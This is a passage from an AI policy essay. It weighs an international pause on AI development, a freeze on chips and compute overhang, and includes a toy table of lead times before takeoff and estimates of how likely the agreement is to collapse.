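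But a freeze on chips also gives up the growth that makes Plan A attractive to the public. The AI Futures Project rejects shutting down AI development completely, partly because it expects support for a shutdown to fade and the race to resume. A chip freeze could lose support for similar reasons, even if its collapse would be less dangerous.

### When a slowdown adds lead time

An overhang makes takeoff faster once the race restarts, but it can't by itself make takeoff begin sooner than it would have without a pause. Developers who start later, with the chips they would have had by then anyway, can't finish earlier. A pause therefore lengthens the lead time measured from the original warning, although the time between the collapse of the deal and takeoff can be very short.

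Suppose that twelve months of research remain before takeoff when a deal begins, and that the deal collapses after three years. The toy example applies the 25-fold speed-up to that research and ignores fixed waiting:

| What happens during the deal | Lead time from the original warning | From the collapse to takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 12 months | No collapse |
| Research stops, chips grow a hundredfold | 36.5 months | 2 weeks |
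| The same, but countries destroy the new chips at the collapse | 48 months | 12 months |
| Chips stay fixed, research continues at a sixth of its pace | 42 months | 6 months |

The second and third rows are optimistic because they leave out banned algorithms that developers could use immediately. Bigger models would also have brought the start of takeoff closer.

The value of the extra two years in the second row depends on what people do with them. While the deal lasted, governments could install monitoring, secure the data centres and study how to control expert-level AI. But they couldn't test models that developers would build only after the deal collapsed, and they would then have two weeks instead of a year to negotiate a new one. A government that relied on the deal and put off its preparations until it failed would have two weeks' warning instead of a year's, though at a later date.

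The AI Futures Project itself estimates a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. If the risk were the same every year, the chance of failure would be about 18% in the first three years and 30% in the next seven. More than half the risk would come after the overhang had passed a hundredfold, so a government that adopted the plan would need to finish its most urgent safety work in the first few years.
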